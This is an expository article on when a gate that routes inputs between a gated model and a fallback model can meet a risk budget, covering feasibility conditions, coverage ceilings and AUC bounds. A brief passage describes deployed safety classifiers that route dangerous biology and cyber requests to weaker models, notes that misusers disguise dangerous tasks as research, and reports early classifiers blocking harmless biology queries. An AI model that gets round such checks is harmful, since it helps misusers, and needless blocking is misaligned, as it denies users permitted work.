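# When can a gate keep a model within a risk budget? The limits set by the share of safe inputs and the gate's accuracy

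## What does the gate decide, and what is it asked to guarantee?

In machine learning, routing means choosing which of several models should handle each input. A gate, one of the simplest routers, is a classifier that scores every input before any model runs and passes the input if its score reaches a threshold. Inputs that pass go to the *gated model*, and the rest go to the *fallback model*. The operator wants few of the passed inputs to turn out badly, but also wants enough inputs to pass to make the gate worthwhile. Raising the threshold usually reduces the share of passed inputs that turn out badly, but it never increases the number that pass.

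In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use a neural network's training settings (learning rate, batch size and so on) to predict how accurate it will become. Each of their 35 datasets holds 2,000 configurations of these settings. The fallback model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 1,500 decision trees and which nobody can read. The gated model is a single decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions. Its depth limit, between 2 and 15 questions, is chosen to give the lowest error on validation data. The gate is a logistic regression on the same settings, and it is meant to identify the configurations on which the tree does only slightly worse than the forest.

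The tree is attractive because people can check it. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to check a model, which is to find the largest gap between its output and that of a trusted reference model, over a set of inputs meant to cover everything conceivable. If both models are decision trees, comparing the overlapping end points of the two flowcharts gives the exact answer. For an ensemble such as a forest, the method gives only bounds. A tree 15 questions deep, grown on 1,100 training configurations, could have hundreds of end points, which stretches the word "interpretable", but the exact calculation still works. Auditing the tree does not cover the inputs that the forest handles.

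The other motive for using a gate is to save computation. Uddin and colleagues estimate that the forest takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as the gate, and the forest doesn't run on inputs the gate passes.

The gated model can also be the stronger of the two. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that watch requests to Claude Fable 5, a model capable enough in biology to help someone build a weapon. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is less able to help a malicious user. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for hacking, with monitors that route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but that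 figure doesn't measure what share of the queries that pass are dangerous.

The term "false positive" is easy to misread because its meaning depends on what the gate scores. Anthropic's classifiers detect danger, so a false positive there is a harmless request that the system blocks, whereas for a gate that scores safety it is an unsafe input that passes.

### Safe compared with what?

Write $f$ for the forest, $g$ for the tree and $y$ for the true value. Uddin and colleagues define the *degradation* on an input $x$ as the extra error from using the tree:

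$$d(x,y) = |y - g(x)| - |y - f(x)|.$$

An input is safe if $d \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. Suppose a configuration reaches an accuracy of 90, the forest predicts 89.5 and the tree predicts 88.8. The errors are 0.5 and 1.2, so $d = 0.7$. The input is safe at $\tau = 1$ and unsafe at $\tau = 0.5$. The tolerance can also be negative. At $\tau = -1.5$, an input is safe only if the tree's error is at least 1.5 lower than the forest's.

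This is a relative standard. If the forest misses by 10 and the tree by 10.5, the input is safe at $\tau = 1$, although both predictions are poor. "Safe" here means not much worse than the fallback model, which the operator would otherwise have used, so how good a safe prediction is depends on how good the fallback model is.

The label also depends on the outcome $y$, so safety is strictly a property of an input together with its outcome. Nobody knows $y$ when the gate has to act, and operators can compute the label only for past cases, after running both models and learning $y$. If the outcome is noisy, two configurations with identical settings can get different labels, and the gate cannot tell them apart because it uses only the settings.

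The scheme works with any yes/no label, including one that doesn't come from subtracting errors. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply the same kind of gate to language models. They use logistic regression on text embeddings (lists of numbers representing the text) to predict whether a cheaper model is good enough for a query. Labels are harder to get for misuse, because someone has to judge harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom.

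### The quantities, counted on 1,000 inputs

In this invented example, 1,000 inputs with known labels, 700 safe and 300 unsafe, are sorted by gate score. The last four columns show the results when the operator sets the threshold at the bottom of that row's band, so that inputs in that band or higher pass.

| Gate score | Safe | Unsafe | Coverage | V | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
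| 0.8 to 1.0 | 210 | 15 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 280 | 75 | 58% | 15.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 140 | 90 | 81% | 22.2% | 90% | 60% |
| below 0.4 | 70 | 120 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The *base safe rate* $\pi$ is the share of all inputs that are safe, here 0.7. It depends on the two models, the tolerance and the stream of inputs, but not on the gate.

With the threshold at 0.6, the gate passes $210 + 280 = 490$ safe inputs and $15 + 75 = 90$ unsafe ones. That is 580 of the 1,000 inputs, so *coverage* is 58%. The *violation rate* $V$ is the share of passed inputs that are unsafe, $90/580$, or 15.5%. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of safe inputs that pass, $490/700 = 70\%$, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unsafe inputs that pass, $90/300 = 30\%$.

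$V$ and FPR are easy to confuse, because both have the 90 unsafe passed inputs on top. FPR divides them by all unsafe inputs and $V$ by all passed inputs. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$V = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7} = 0.155.$$

The formula shows that a gate's violation rate depends on the share of safe inputs as well as on the gate's TPR and FPR. If TPR stays at 70% and FPR at 30%, but only 40% of inputs are safe, $V$ rises to 39%.

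Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves gives the *ROC curve*. In the table it runs from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.30), (0.30, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.90) to (1, 1). The area under it, the *AUC*, equals the chance that a random safe input scores above a random unsafe one. The table has $700 \times 300 = 210{,}000$ such pairs. The safe input scores higher in 158,025 of them, counting each pair in the same band as half, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

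### What the operator wants guaranteed

The *risk budget* $\alpha$ is the highest violation rate the operator accepts. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the best threshold in the table is 0.6, because it has the largest coverage with $V \le \alpha$; a threshold of 0.4 exceeds the budget. With $\alpha = 0.05$, no threshold in the table is within budget. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) lists maximising coverage within a risk budget as one of two standard problems, the other being to minimise risk at a fixed coverage. Whether any threshold can meet a given budget depends on $\pi$ and on the ratio of TPR to FPR.

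In practice the operator never has the true table. There is only a sample, the *calibration set*: labelled examples that played no part in training. A lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. So the promise that Uddin and colleagues aim for has a second probability wrapped around the first:

$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big(d > \tau \,\big|\, s(X) \ge t^*\big) > \alpha\Big) \le \delta.$$

Here $s(X)$ is the gate's score and $t^*$ is the threshold the operator chose using the calibration data. The inner probability is the violation rate $V(t^*)$ over future inputs, and the outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold has a violation rate of at most $\alpha$. This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration and deployment inputs are drawn in the same way.

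With $\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the operator can say with 90% confidence that the tree's error is more than one unit worse than the forest's on at most a fifth of the configurations it is given. The tolerance $\tau$ sets whether a single input counts as safe, so changing it changes the share of safe inputs, $\pi$, before the gate does anything. Across the 35 datasets, loosening $\tau$ from 0.5 to 2 raised the average $\pi$ from 0.66 to 0.82 with the same forest and tree. The budget $\alpha$ limits the share of passed inputs that are unsafe. The *failure probability* $\delta$ concerns only the calibration data. If many operators each drew their own calibration set, up to a tenth of them could expect to get a gate that is over budget, and it would stay over budget for as long as they used it. The 90% confidence is not the probability that a passed input is safe.

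The guarantee does not set a minimum coverage. If no threshold looks good enough, the procedure of Uddin and colleagues sets $t^* = \infty$ and passes nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the gate useless. The guarantee also does not limit how severe a violation can be. At $\tau = 1$, an input with $d = 1.1$ counts as much as one with $d = 40$.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, let the harm vary in size and distinguish the average risk per trusted case from the total risk over all cases. At threshold 0.6 in the table, the first is 15.5% (90 of the 580 passed) and the second is 9% (90 of all 1,000), so a budget is ambiguous until the operator specifies which one it limits.

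### Deciding before any model runs

Other routers run at least one model before deciding. A *cascade* runs the cheap model on every input and escalates to the expensive one when the cheap model's confidence is low. An *agreement check* runs both and uses the cheap model's answer if $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \tau$. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates a threshold for routing between a primary model and a more conservative "Guardian", which may be a human expert. Uddin and colleagues also class this as a method that has to run a model before it can route.

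Suppose a single run costs $c_s$ for the gate, $c_g$ for the tree and $c_f$ for the forest, and that 58% of inputs stay with the tree. The average cost per input is then

- gate: $c_s + 0.58\,c_g + 0.42\,c_f$
- cascade: $c_g + 0.42\,c_f$
- agreement check: $c_g + c_f$

The agreement check saves no computation, since the forest has already run. Against the cascade, the gate saves $0.42\,c_g - c_s$. Uddin and colleagues cite this saving as a reason to decide from the input, but the argument is weak for their own pair of models, because answering at most 15 yes/no questions takes about as little computation as running the gate. The saving matters when the gated model needs a lot of computation, as a language model does.

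Agreement is also a stricter test than safety. By the triangle inequality, $d$ can never exceed $|f(x) - g(x)|$, so an input is always safe if the two models agree within $\tau$. But an input can also be safe when they disagree by more than $\tau$. Suppose the truth is 90, the forest predicts 85 and the tree predicts 95. Both models are off by 5, so $d = 0$ and the input is safe, but an agreement check with $\tau$ below 10 would reject it because the predictions are 10 apart.

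A gate decides before the model answers, so it can't use the model's output or the model's confidence in that output, which can show that an input was hard even when nothing in the input did. This loss is more serious for misuse because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Deployed systems therefore combine gating with checks on the output. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes some blocks that come before the model has produced any output and others that interrupt an answer midway. Only the first kind is strictly a gate. Its input is everything the model reads, including files and search results that the user never typed.

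### From refusing to answer to handing over

The gate developed from a simpler device, a classifier that can decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition and worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. His analysis assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known.

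El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve from a finite sample when some available classifier is perfect. If the learner chooses among finitely many classifiers, it can guarantee zero errors on the inputs it accepts, and the share it rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. With infinitely many classifiers, the same guarantee can leave no coverage. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input. The possibility that a risk budget leaves no coverage was therefore known well before anyone applied it to gates.

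Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the idea to deep networks, with a guarantee of the same nested form. As the score they used the network's own largest output value, which makes the method output-based. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they guaranteed an error of at most 1% with $\delta = 0.001$ while still answering about 78% of the inputs. (In both of these papers $g$ stands for the rule that accepts or rejects, not for a second model.)

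Uddin, Khider and Bauer change three things in this scheme. A rejected input goes to another model instead of going unanswered, the loss is degradation relative to that model instead of plain error, and the score depends only on the input. They also ask how well a gate must separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, given the base safe rate $\pi$ and a risk budget, for at least one threshold to meet that budget.

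## When can the risk budget be met at all?

Bayes' rule gives the violation rate $V$ from $\pi$, TPR and FPR, so a budget on $V$ is really a condition on those three numbers. The condition is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an input is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Before gating they are $(1-\pi)/\pi$. Among the passed inputs they are

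$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}},$$

so the gate divides the odds by TPR/FPR. Since $V/(1-V)$ rises with $V$, the budget $V \le \alpha$ holds exactly when these odds are at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \;\ge\; C = \frac{(1-\pi)/\pi}{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

Uddin and colleagues call this the feasibility condition. $C$ is the odds that an input is unsafe divided by the odds the budget allows. If $C = 5$, a safe input must be at least five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one.

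In the earlier example of 700 safe and 300 unsafe inputs, the odds of unsafe are 3 to 7. A budget of $\alpha = 0.2$ allows odds of 1 to 4, so $C = 1.71$. TPR/FPR is 6 at a threshold of 0.8, 2.33 at 0.6 and 1.5 at 0.4, so the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6 meet the budget and 0.4 does not. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the allowed odds are 1 to 19 and $C$ is 8.1, which is higher than TPR/FPR at any threshold in the table.

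The ratio is undefined when FPR is 0. If the gate passes some safe inputs and no unsafe ones, then $V = 0$ and the gate meets every budget, including $\alpha = 0$. If it passes no inputs, $V$ is also undefined.

On a plot of TPR against FPR, the condition $\mathrm{TPR} \ge C \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ holds in the region on or above the line of slope $C$ through the origin. Uddin and colleagues state that a gate can meet the budget if and only if its ROC curve touches this region. The test has to exclude the origin, where the gate passes nothing, because every ROC curve starts there and every gate would otherwise qualify.

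### When no gate is needed

Passing every input gives TPR = FPR = 1, a ratio of 1, which is enough if $C \le 1$. Multiplying out $(1-\pi)(1-\alpha) \le \pi\alpha$ and cancelling $\pi\alpha$ leaves $\pi \ge 1-\alpha$. The same condition follows directly from the violation rate, which is $1-\pi$ when every input passes and must be at most $\alpha$. When it holds, the operator can send everything to the gated model and switch off the fallback model. A gate might lower $V$ further, but it isn't needed to meet the budget.

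If $C > 1$, the gate has to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones better than chance. A gate that passes inputs at random has TPR = FPR, so $V$ stays at $1-\pi$ however few inputs it passes.

The table applies the formula to the average base safe rates that Uddin and colleagues measured for the forest and the tree.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Base safe rate $\pi$ | $C$ at $\alpha = 0.2$ | $C$ at $\alpha = 0.05$ | $C$ at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
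| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 4.2 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 51 |
| 0.0 | 0.43 | 5.3 | 25 | 131 |
| −1.0 | 0.16 | 21 | 100 | 520 |

With a budget of 20%, only the top row needs no gate. Its 0.82 is an average over 35 datasets, some of which probably fall below 0.8 and do need one. The averages also make the budget look slightly easier to meet than it is. $C$ climbs steeply as $\pi$ gets small, so the mean of the datasets' own values of $C$ is at least as high as the value computed from the mean $\pi$.

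In the bottom row, 1,000 inputs contain 160 safe ones and 840 unsafe ones. A gate that passes half the safe inputs, 80 of them, can let through only 20 of the 840 unsafe ones before $V$ exceeds 20%. Uddin and colleagues report that no point on their gates' ROC curves reached the required ratio of 21, and their procedure passed nothing. These gates weren't unusually bad at telling the inputs apart. Their median AUC was 0.70, against 0.59 at $\tau = 2$, where the average coverage was 66%. The stricter tolerance raised the requirement by much more than it improved the gates. (How high an AUC has to be to guarantee success is the subject of the next section.)

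Tightening the budget from 20% to 1% cuts the allowed odds from 1 in 4 to 1 in 99 and multiplies every $C$ by almost 25. For small budgets, halving $\alpha$ roughly doubles $C$. With a 1% budget, a gate at $\pi = 0.82$ needs about the same ratio as a gate at $\pi = 0.16$ with a 20% budget, and the operator can do without a gate only if at least 99% of inputs are safe.

### Which inputs should pass first?

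Among gates that pass a given share of the safe inputs, such as 70%, the best one lets through the smallest share of the unsafe inputs, because that makes TPR/FPR as large as possible. Let $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be how common an input like $x$ is among safe inputs, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)$ how common it is among unsafe ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about testing one hypothesis against another, the best gate passes the inputs with the highest *likelihood ratio*, $p_{\text{safe}}(x)/p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)$. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the lemma to classifiers that may decline to answer, and the same argument applies to a gate.

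Suppose a gate passes a group of inputs that contains 6% of all safe inputs and 3% of all unsafe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. It rejects another group that contains 6% of the safe inputs and 1% of the unsafe ones, which gives a ratio of 6. Passing the second group instead of the first leaves TPR unchanged and lowers FPR by two percentage points. The operator can keep making such swaps until every passed input has a ratio at least as high as every rejected one.

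By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid x)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}.$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being safe. The left-hand side is the posterior odds. Uddin and colleagues mislabel it the likelihood ratio, but this doesn't affect the ranking. In the earlier table, the top score band holds 30% of the safe inputs and 5% of the unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying by 7/3 gives odds of 14 to 1, which matches the counts of 210 and 15.

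A gate can meet a risk budget $\alpha$ only if its features identify some group of inputs, however small, that are safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because $V$ is the average probability of being unsafe among the passed inputs, so it can't be $\alpha$ or less unless some of those inputs have a probability of $\alpha$ or less. Finding one such group is also enough, because the gate can pass that group and nothing else. If random noise in the outcome gave every configuration at least a 25% chance of being unsafe, no gate could meet a 20% budget, however much data the operator collected. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. They expect low coverage where degradation comes mostly from noise, whatever the gate or the calibration.

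Real gates only estimate the probability that an input is safe. Uddin and colleagues write that logistic regression produces scores that rise with the likelihood ratio, but this is true only if the real odds of safety rise with the weighted sum of settings that the regression computes. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) explains that the ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio rule is never below that of any other rule and is concave, meaning that it gets flatter from left to right. On a concave curve, raising the threshold never lowers TPR/FPR. An imperfect ranking can put dents in the curve, and a stricter threshold can then lower TPR/FPR, which raises the violation rate.

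Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, prove a related result for a classifier that assigns each input to one of two classes or leaves it undecided. The rule that leaves the fewest inputs undecided again depends on the likelihood ratio, but with two thresholds. Instead of $V$, they limit the share of wrong decisions among inputs that truly belong to a given class and receive a decision. This share doesn't depend on the proportions of the two classes.

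Their optimal rule may also have to randomise among inputs exactly at a threshold, and randomising can help a gate with tied scores too. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 lets in another 140 safe and 90 unsafe inputs, which pushes the violation rate above the 20% budget. If the gate can't distinguish between these additional inputs, it can pass a random 59% of them. Coverage then rises from 58% to about 72%, and the expected violation rate is 20%.

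### The coverage ceiling

A gate that meets the budget on a handful of inputs may not be worth running. Simple counting limits how many inputs any gate can pass. If the gate passes a share $c$ of all inputs, the safe ones among them make up $(1-V)c$ of all inputs, and this can't exceed $\pi$. With $V \le \alpha$,

$$c \le \frac{\pi}{1-V} \le \frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

Coverage can't exceed 1 either, so the ceiling is the smaller of 1 and $\pi/(1-\alpha)$. A perfect gate reaches it by passing every safe input, then adding unsafe ones until it reaches the risk budget. With $\pi = 0.66$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, out of 1,000 inputs it passes all 660 safe ones and 165 unsafe ones, for a coverage of 82.5%. On the ROC plot, this gate is where the line of slope $C$ meets the top edge, at FPR = $1/C$.

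At the same budget, the ceiling is 92.5% for $\pi = 0.74$, about 54% for $\pi = 0.43$ and 20% for $\pi = 0.16$. Uddin and colleagues compare their gate with an oracle that passes exactly the safe inputs. They describe the oracle's coverage as an upper bound, but a gate can exceed it and still meet the budget. At $\tau = 1$ the oracle covers 74% of inputs, and a 20% budget allows another 18.5% that are unsafe. An operator might well choose not to pass those extra inputs, since the tree is known to do badly on them.

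Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the same ceiling in terms of accuracy. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to coverage $a$, and accuracy $a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. They trace the shortfall of real classifiers to noisy outcomes, models too limited to learn the right rule, ranking errors and finite data. Recalibration, which rescales scores so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the inputs.

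The ceiling is easy to compute and can rule out a model before anyone builds a gate for it. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use it this way for rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They gave language models a patient's recorded findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for five ranked diagnoses, each with a confidence. The system endorses the top diagnosis if its confidence is high enough and otherwise refers the case for review. An input is "safe" here if the top diagnosis is correct. The confidence comes from the model's output, so this isn't strictly a gate, but the counting argument works for any score.

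Their sample of 2,000 patients included 939 with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people per million. Eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers gave the right top diagnosis for between 0.7% and 4.6% of these patients. Suppose the hospital wants the system to endorse 10% of cases and at least half of the endorsed diagnoses to be right ($\alpha = 0.5$). For every 1,000 ultra-rare patients, the system must then endorse 100 diagnoses, and at least 50 of them, or 5% of all patients, must be right. The best small model is right about only 46. Even if all 46 were among the 100 endorsed, accuracy would be 46%. Averaging by disease instead of by patient gives 1.3% to 4.9%, which is still below the required 5% for all eight models.

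One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, separates its right answers on these patients from its wrong ones very well, with an AUC of 0.905. But it is right on only 4.3% of the patients, so its accuracy at 10% coverage can't exceed 43%, and the 10% coverage requirement rules it out. A good enough confidence score might still reach the required ratio $C$, which is about 22, on a small number of patients.

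More accurate models can pass the same check. Two of five models specialised for medicine were right on 6.7% and 7.6% of the ultra-rare cases, while three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 were right on 15.8% to 22.4%. Using their own confidence, all three DeepSeek configurations exceeded 50% accuracy at 10% coverage when Jiang and colleagues broke ties in the models' favour, but only one did with random tie-breaking.

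Passing the check does not guarantee that the risk budget will be met. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that was right on 4.6% of cases, could at best reach 100% accuracy if it endorsed only 2% or 3% of them. Its actual accuracy at those rates was about 11%, because its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

### Raising the share of safe inputs

A higher $\pi$ lowers $C$ and raises the coverage ceiling. The operator can raise $\pi$ just by loosening the tolerance $\tau$. In the forest and tree experiments, moving $\tau$ from −1 to 0.5 raised the average $\pi$ from 0.16 to 0.66 and cut $C$ at a 20% budget from 21 to 2.1. But meeting the budget then guarantees less, because an input counts as safe even if the tree's error is half a point worse than the forest's.

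Jiang and colleagues also tried a looser standard, counting a case as a success if the correct diagnosis was in the top five. The number of small models that the ceiling ruled out fell from eight to four, but the clinician then has up to five diagnoses to investigate instead of one.

Changing $\tau$ also changes what the gate has to learn and therefore its ROC curve, so an operator can't assume that a gate will keep its old TPR and FPR while $C$ falls. Uddin and colleagues also warn against using the calibration data to choose $\tau$. The guarantee keeps its stated failure probability only if the operator chooses $\tau$ on separate data or uses a procedure that accounts for the choice.

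Improving the gated model raises $\pi$ without weakening the standard. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used about a million single-turn queries to measure how much of large cloud models' work a language model on a local machine can do. A local answer to a chat query counted as a success if a judging model rated it at least as good as a large reference model's answer, while an answer to a question with a known answer had to be correct. The best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. If we treat those rates as $\pi$, $C$ at a 20% budget falls from about 13 to 1.6, and the coverage ceiling rises from 29% to 89%. For questions with known answers, this standard is stricter than the relative one in Uddin and colleagues' work, because a question that both models get wrong counts as unsafe.

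The improvement requires more memory and power. Among the 2025 models, the average success rate ranged from 49.6% for Qwen3-4B to 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has thirty times as many parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a rate of 88.7% when each query goes to the local model that answers it best. That rate would meet a 20% risk budget without a gate between local and cloud models, but choosing the best local model for each query is another routing problem.

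A decision tree has less room to improve. The experiments already used the best-performing depth, so adding questions probably wouldn't help much, and a more accurate kind of model would probably be harder to read than the tree.

Because safety is relative to the fallback model, $\pi$ also rises when the fallback gets worse. Uddin and colleagues repeated their experiment with a neural network in place of the forest. The tree did at least as well as the network on 63% of configurations, compared with 43% when the fallback was the forest. At $\tau = 0$ and a 20% budget, this lowers $C$ from 5.3 to 2.4, although the tree is no more accurate than before.

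## How well must the gate separate safe from unsafe inputs?

The required ratio $C$ applies to one threshold at a time, but people usually summarise a gate by its AUC, which covers all thresholds. Uddin and colleagues prove two results that help an operator who knows $\pi$, $\alpha$ and the AUC determine whether some threshold meets the budget. Each result gives an AUC high enough to guarantee such a threshold, but a gate with a lower AUC may have one too.

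### How high an AUC is enough?

Write $\mathrm{TPR}(u)$ for the height of the ROC curve where FPR is $u$, so that the AUC is the integral of $\mathrm{TPR}(u)$ from 0 to 1. Suppose no threshold meets the budget. Then $\mathrm{TPR}(u) < Cu$ for every $u > 0$, so the whole curve lies below the line of slope $C$, and the area under the curve is smaller than the area under the line:

$$\mathrm{AUC} < \int_0^1 Cu\,du = \frac{C}{2}.$$

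If the AUC is at least $C/2$, the supposition is false, so at least one threshold meets the budget. This holds for an ROC curve of any shape. Uddin and colleagues caution that the threshold might be "degenerate", but $u$ is above 0 there, so the gate passes some inputs, though perhaps very few.

The $C/2$ bound is informative only when $C$ is between 1 and 2. If $C \le 1$, the operator can pass everything. At $C = 2$ the bound is an AUC of 1, a perfect ranking, and for larger $C$ it is above 1, which no gate can reach. $C$ is between 1 and 2 only if $\pi$ is between 0.67 and 0.8 for a 20% budget, or between 0.98 and 0.99 for a 1% budget.

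The bound is weak because the line of slope $C$ climbs above 1 at $u = 1/C$, while TPR can never exceed 1. Capping the line at 1 gives a smaller area:

$$\mathrm{AUC} < \int_0^{1/C} Cu\,du + \int_{1/C}^1 1\,du = \frac{1}{2C} + 1 - \frac{1}{C} = 1 - \frac{1}{2C}.$$

So for $C > 1$, an AUC of at least $1 - 1/(2C)$ is enough. This is always lower than $C/2$, by $(C-1)^2/(2C)$.

Uddin and colleagues state the $1 - 1/(2C)$ bound only for concave ROC curves and use concavity to prove it, but the calculation here doesn't need concavity. If no threshold meets the budget, then $\mathrm{TPR}(u) < Cu$ whatever the shape of the curve, and $\mathrm{TPR}(u) \le 1$ always. The bound therefore holds for every gate and makes the $C/2$ bound redundant.

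The table gives both bounds at a 20% budget, using the average base safe rates from the forest and tree experiments.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | $\pi$ | $C$ | $C/2$ | $1 - 1/(2C)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 2.1 | above 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.0 | 0.43 | 5.3 | above 1 | 0.91 |
| −1.0 | 0.16 | 21 | above 1 | 0.976 |

(Uddin and colleagues print 0.88 and 0.95 for the last two rows of the final column. Their formula doesn't give those values at the average $\pi$, though they may have averaged the bound over datasets.)

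As the budget or the base safe rate shrinks towards 0, $C$ grows without limit and $1 - 1/(2C)$ approaches 1. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so Uddin and colleagues' conclusion that "near-perfect ranking is required" doesn't follow from them.

### What does concavity add?

Gneiting and Vogel (2018) prove in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that an ROC curve is concave exactly when the probability of being safe never falls as the score rises. The slope of the curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio of inputs with that score.

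When the curve is concave, a stricter threshold never lowers TPR/FPR, so the operator can look for a workable threshold among the strictest ones. For any two false positive rates $a < b$, a concave curve that starts at the origin has $\mathrm{TPR}(a)$ at least $a/b$ times $\mathrm{TPR}(b)$. Dividing by $a$ shows that the ratio at $a$ is at least as high as the ratio at $b$. As FPR goes to 0, the ratio approaches the curve's initial slope, $L$, so some threshold meets the budget if $L$ is greater than $C$, and none does if $L$ is less than $C$.

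Gneiting and Vogel note that measured curves are seldom concave. Suppose the top band of scores holds 2% of the safe inputs and 1% of the unsafe ones, and the next band holds 8% and 1%. A threshold that passes only the top band has a ratio of 2, while one that passes both bands has a ratio of 10% to 2%, or 5. At $C = 4$, only the looser threshold succeeds.

The usual repair is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring bands that are in the wrong order and gives all their inputs the same score. This makes the measured curve concave. The algorithm can't make an unachievable budget achievable, because if every point of the original curve lies below the line of slope $C$, so does every point it adds. In the example, the merged band still has a ratio of 5. Passing only the second band would give a ratio of 8, but a gate with a single threshold can't do that.

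### A gate with an AUC of 0.975 that fails

The bound $1 - 1/(2C)$ can't be lowered, even for concave curves. Uddin and colleagues show this with the curve $\min(Lu, 1)$, which rises with slope $L$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Its AUC is $1 - 1/(2L)$. If $L$ is just below $C$, the AUC is just below the bound and no threshold meets the budget.

Take $\pi = 0.16$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, so that $C = 21$ and the bound is 0.976, and let $L = 20$. The AUC is then 0.975. Out of 10,000 inputs, 1,600 are safe and 8,400 are unsafe. The gate puts all 1,600 safe inputs into a top group, together with 5% of the unsafe ones, which is 420. Within this group the scores are random. Passing the whole group gives

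$$V = \frac{420}{1600 + 420} = 0.208.$$

A stricter threshold passes fewer inputs from the same mixture, so the expected violation rate $V$ stays at 0.208. A looser threshold adds only unsafe inputs, so no threshold brings $V$ below 0.208.

This gate is excellent by most standards. It finds every safe input and rejects 95% of the unsafe ones, and it could pass 20% of all inputs if the operator raised the budget to 21%. But it cannot pick out a purer group within its top group, which a 20% budget requires.

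### Gates with low AUCs that succeed

At the other extreme, suppose a gate recognises 1% of the safe inputs with certainty and gives random scores to everything else. Its AUC is 0.505, barely above chance, but it can meet any budget, even 0, by passing only the inputs it recognises. At $\pi = 0.16$, it passes 16 of every 10,000 inputs. If it ranked the remaining inputs backwards, its AUC would drop to 0.01 and the same 16 would still pass. Meeting a budget therefore requires no minimum AUC, although a concave ROC curve always has an AUC of at least 0.5.

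Smooth score distributions can behave in the same way. Suppose the scores of unsafe inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of safe inputs follow one with mean $m$ and the same standard deviation. The AUC is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The likelihood ratio at score $t$ is

$$\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(t)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(t)} = e^{\,mt - m^2/2}.$$

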